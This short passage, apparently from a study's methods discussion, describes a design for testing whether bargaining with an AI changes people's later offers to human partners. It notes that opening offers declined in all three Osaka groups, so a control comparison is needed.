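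To test whether bargaining with an AI changes how people later bargain with each other, researchers could compare the offers people make to a new human partner after bargaining with an AI, after bargaining with a person, and without any earlier partner. Opening offers fell over the rounds in all three Osaka groups, so lower offers to the new partner would not be enough to show that the AI was responsible.
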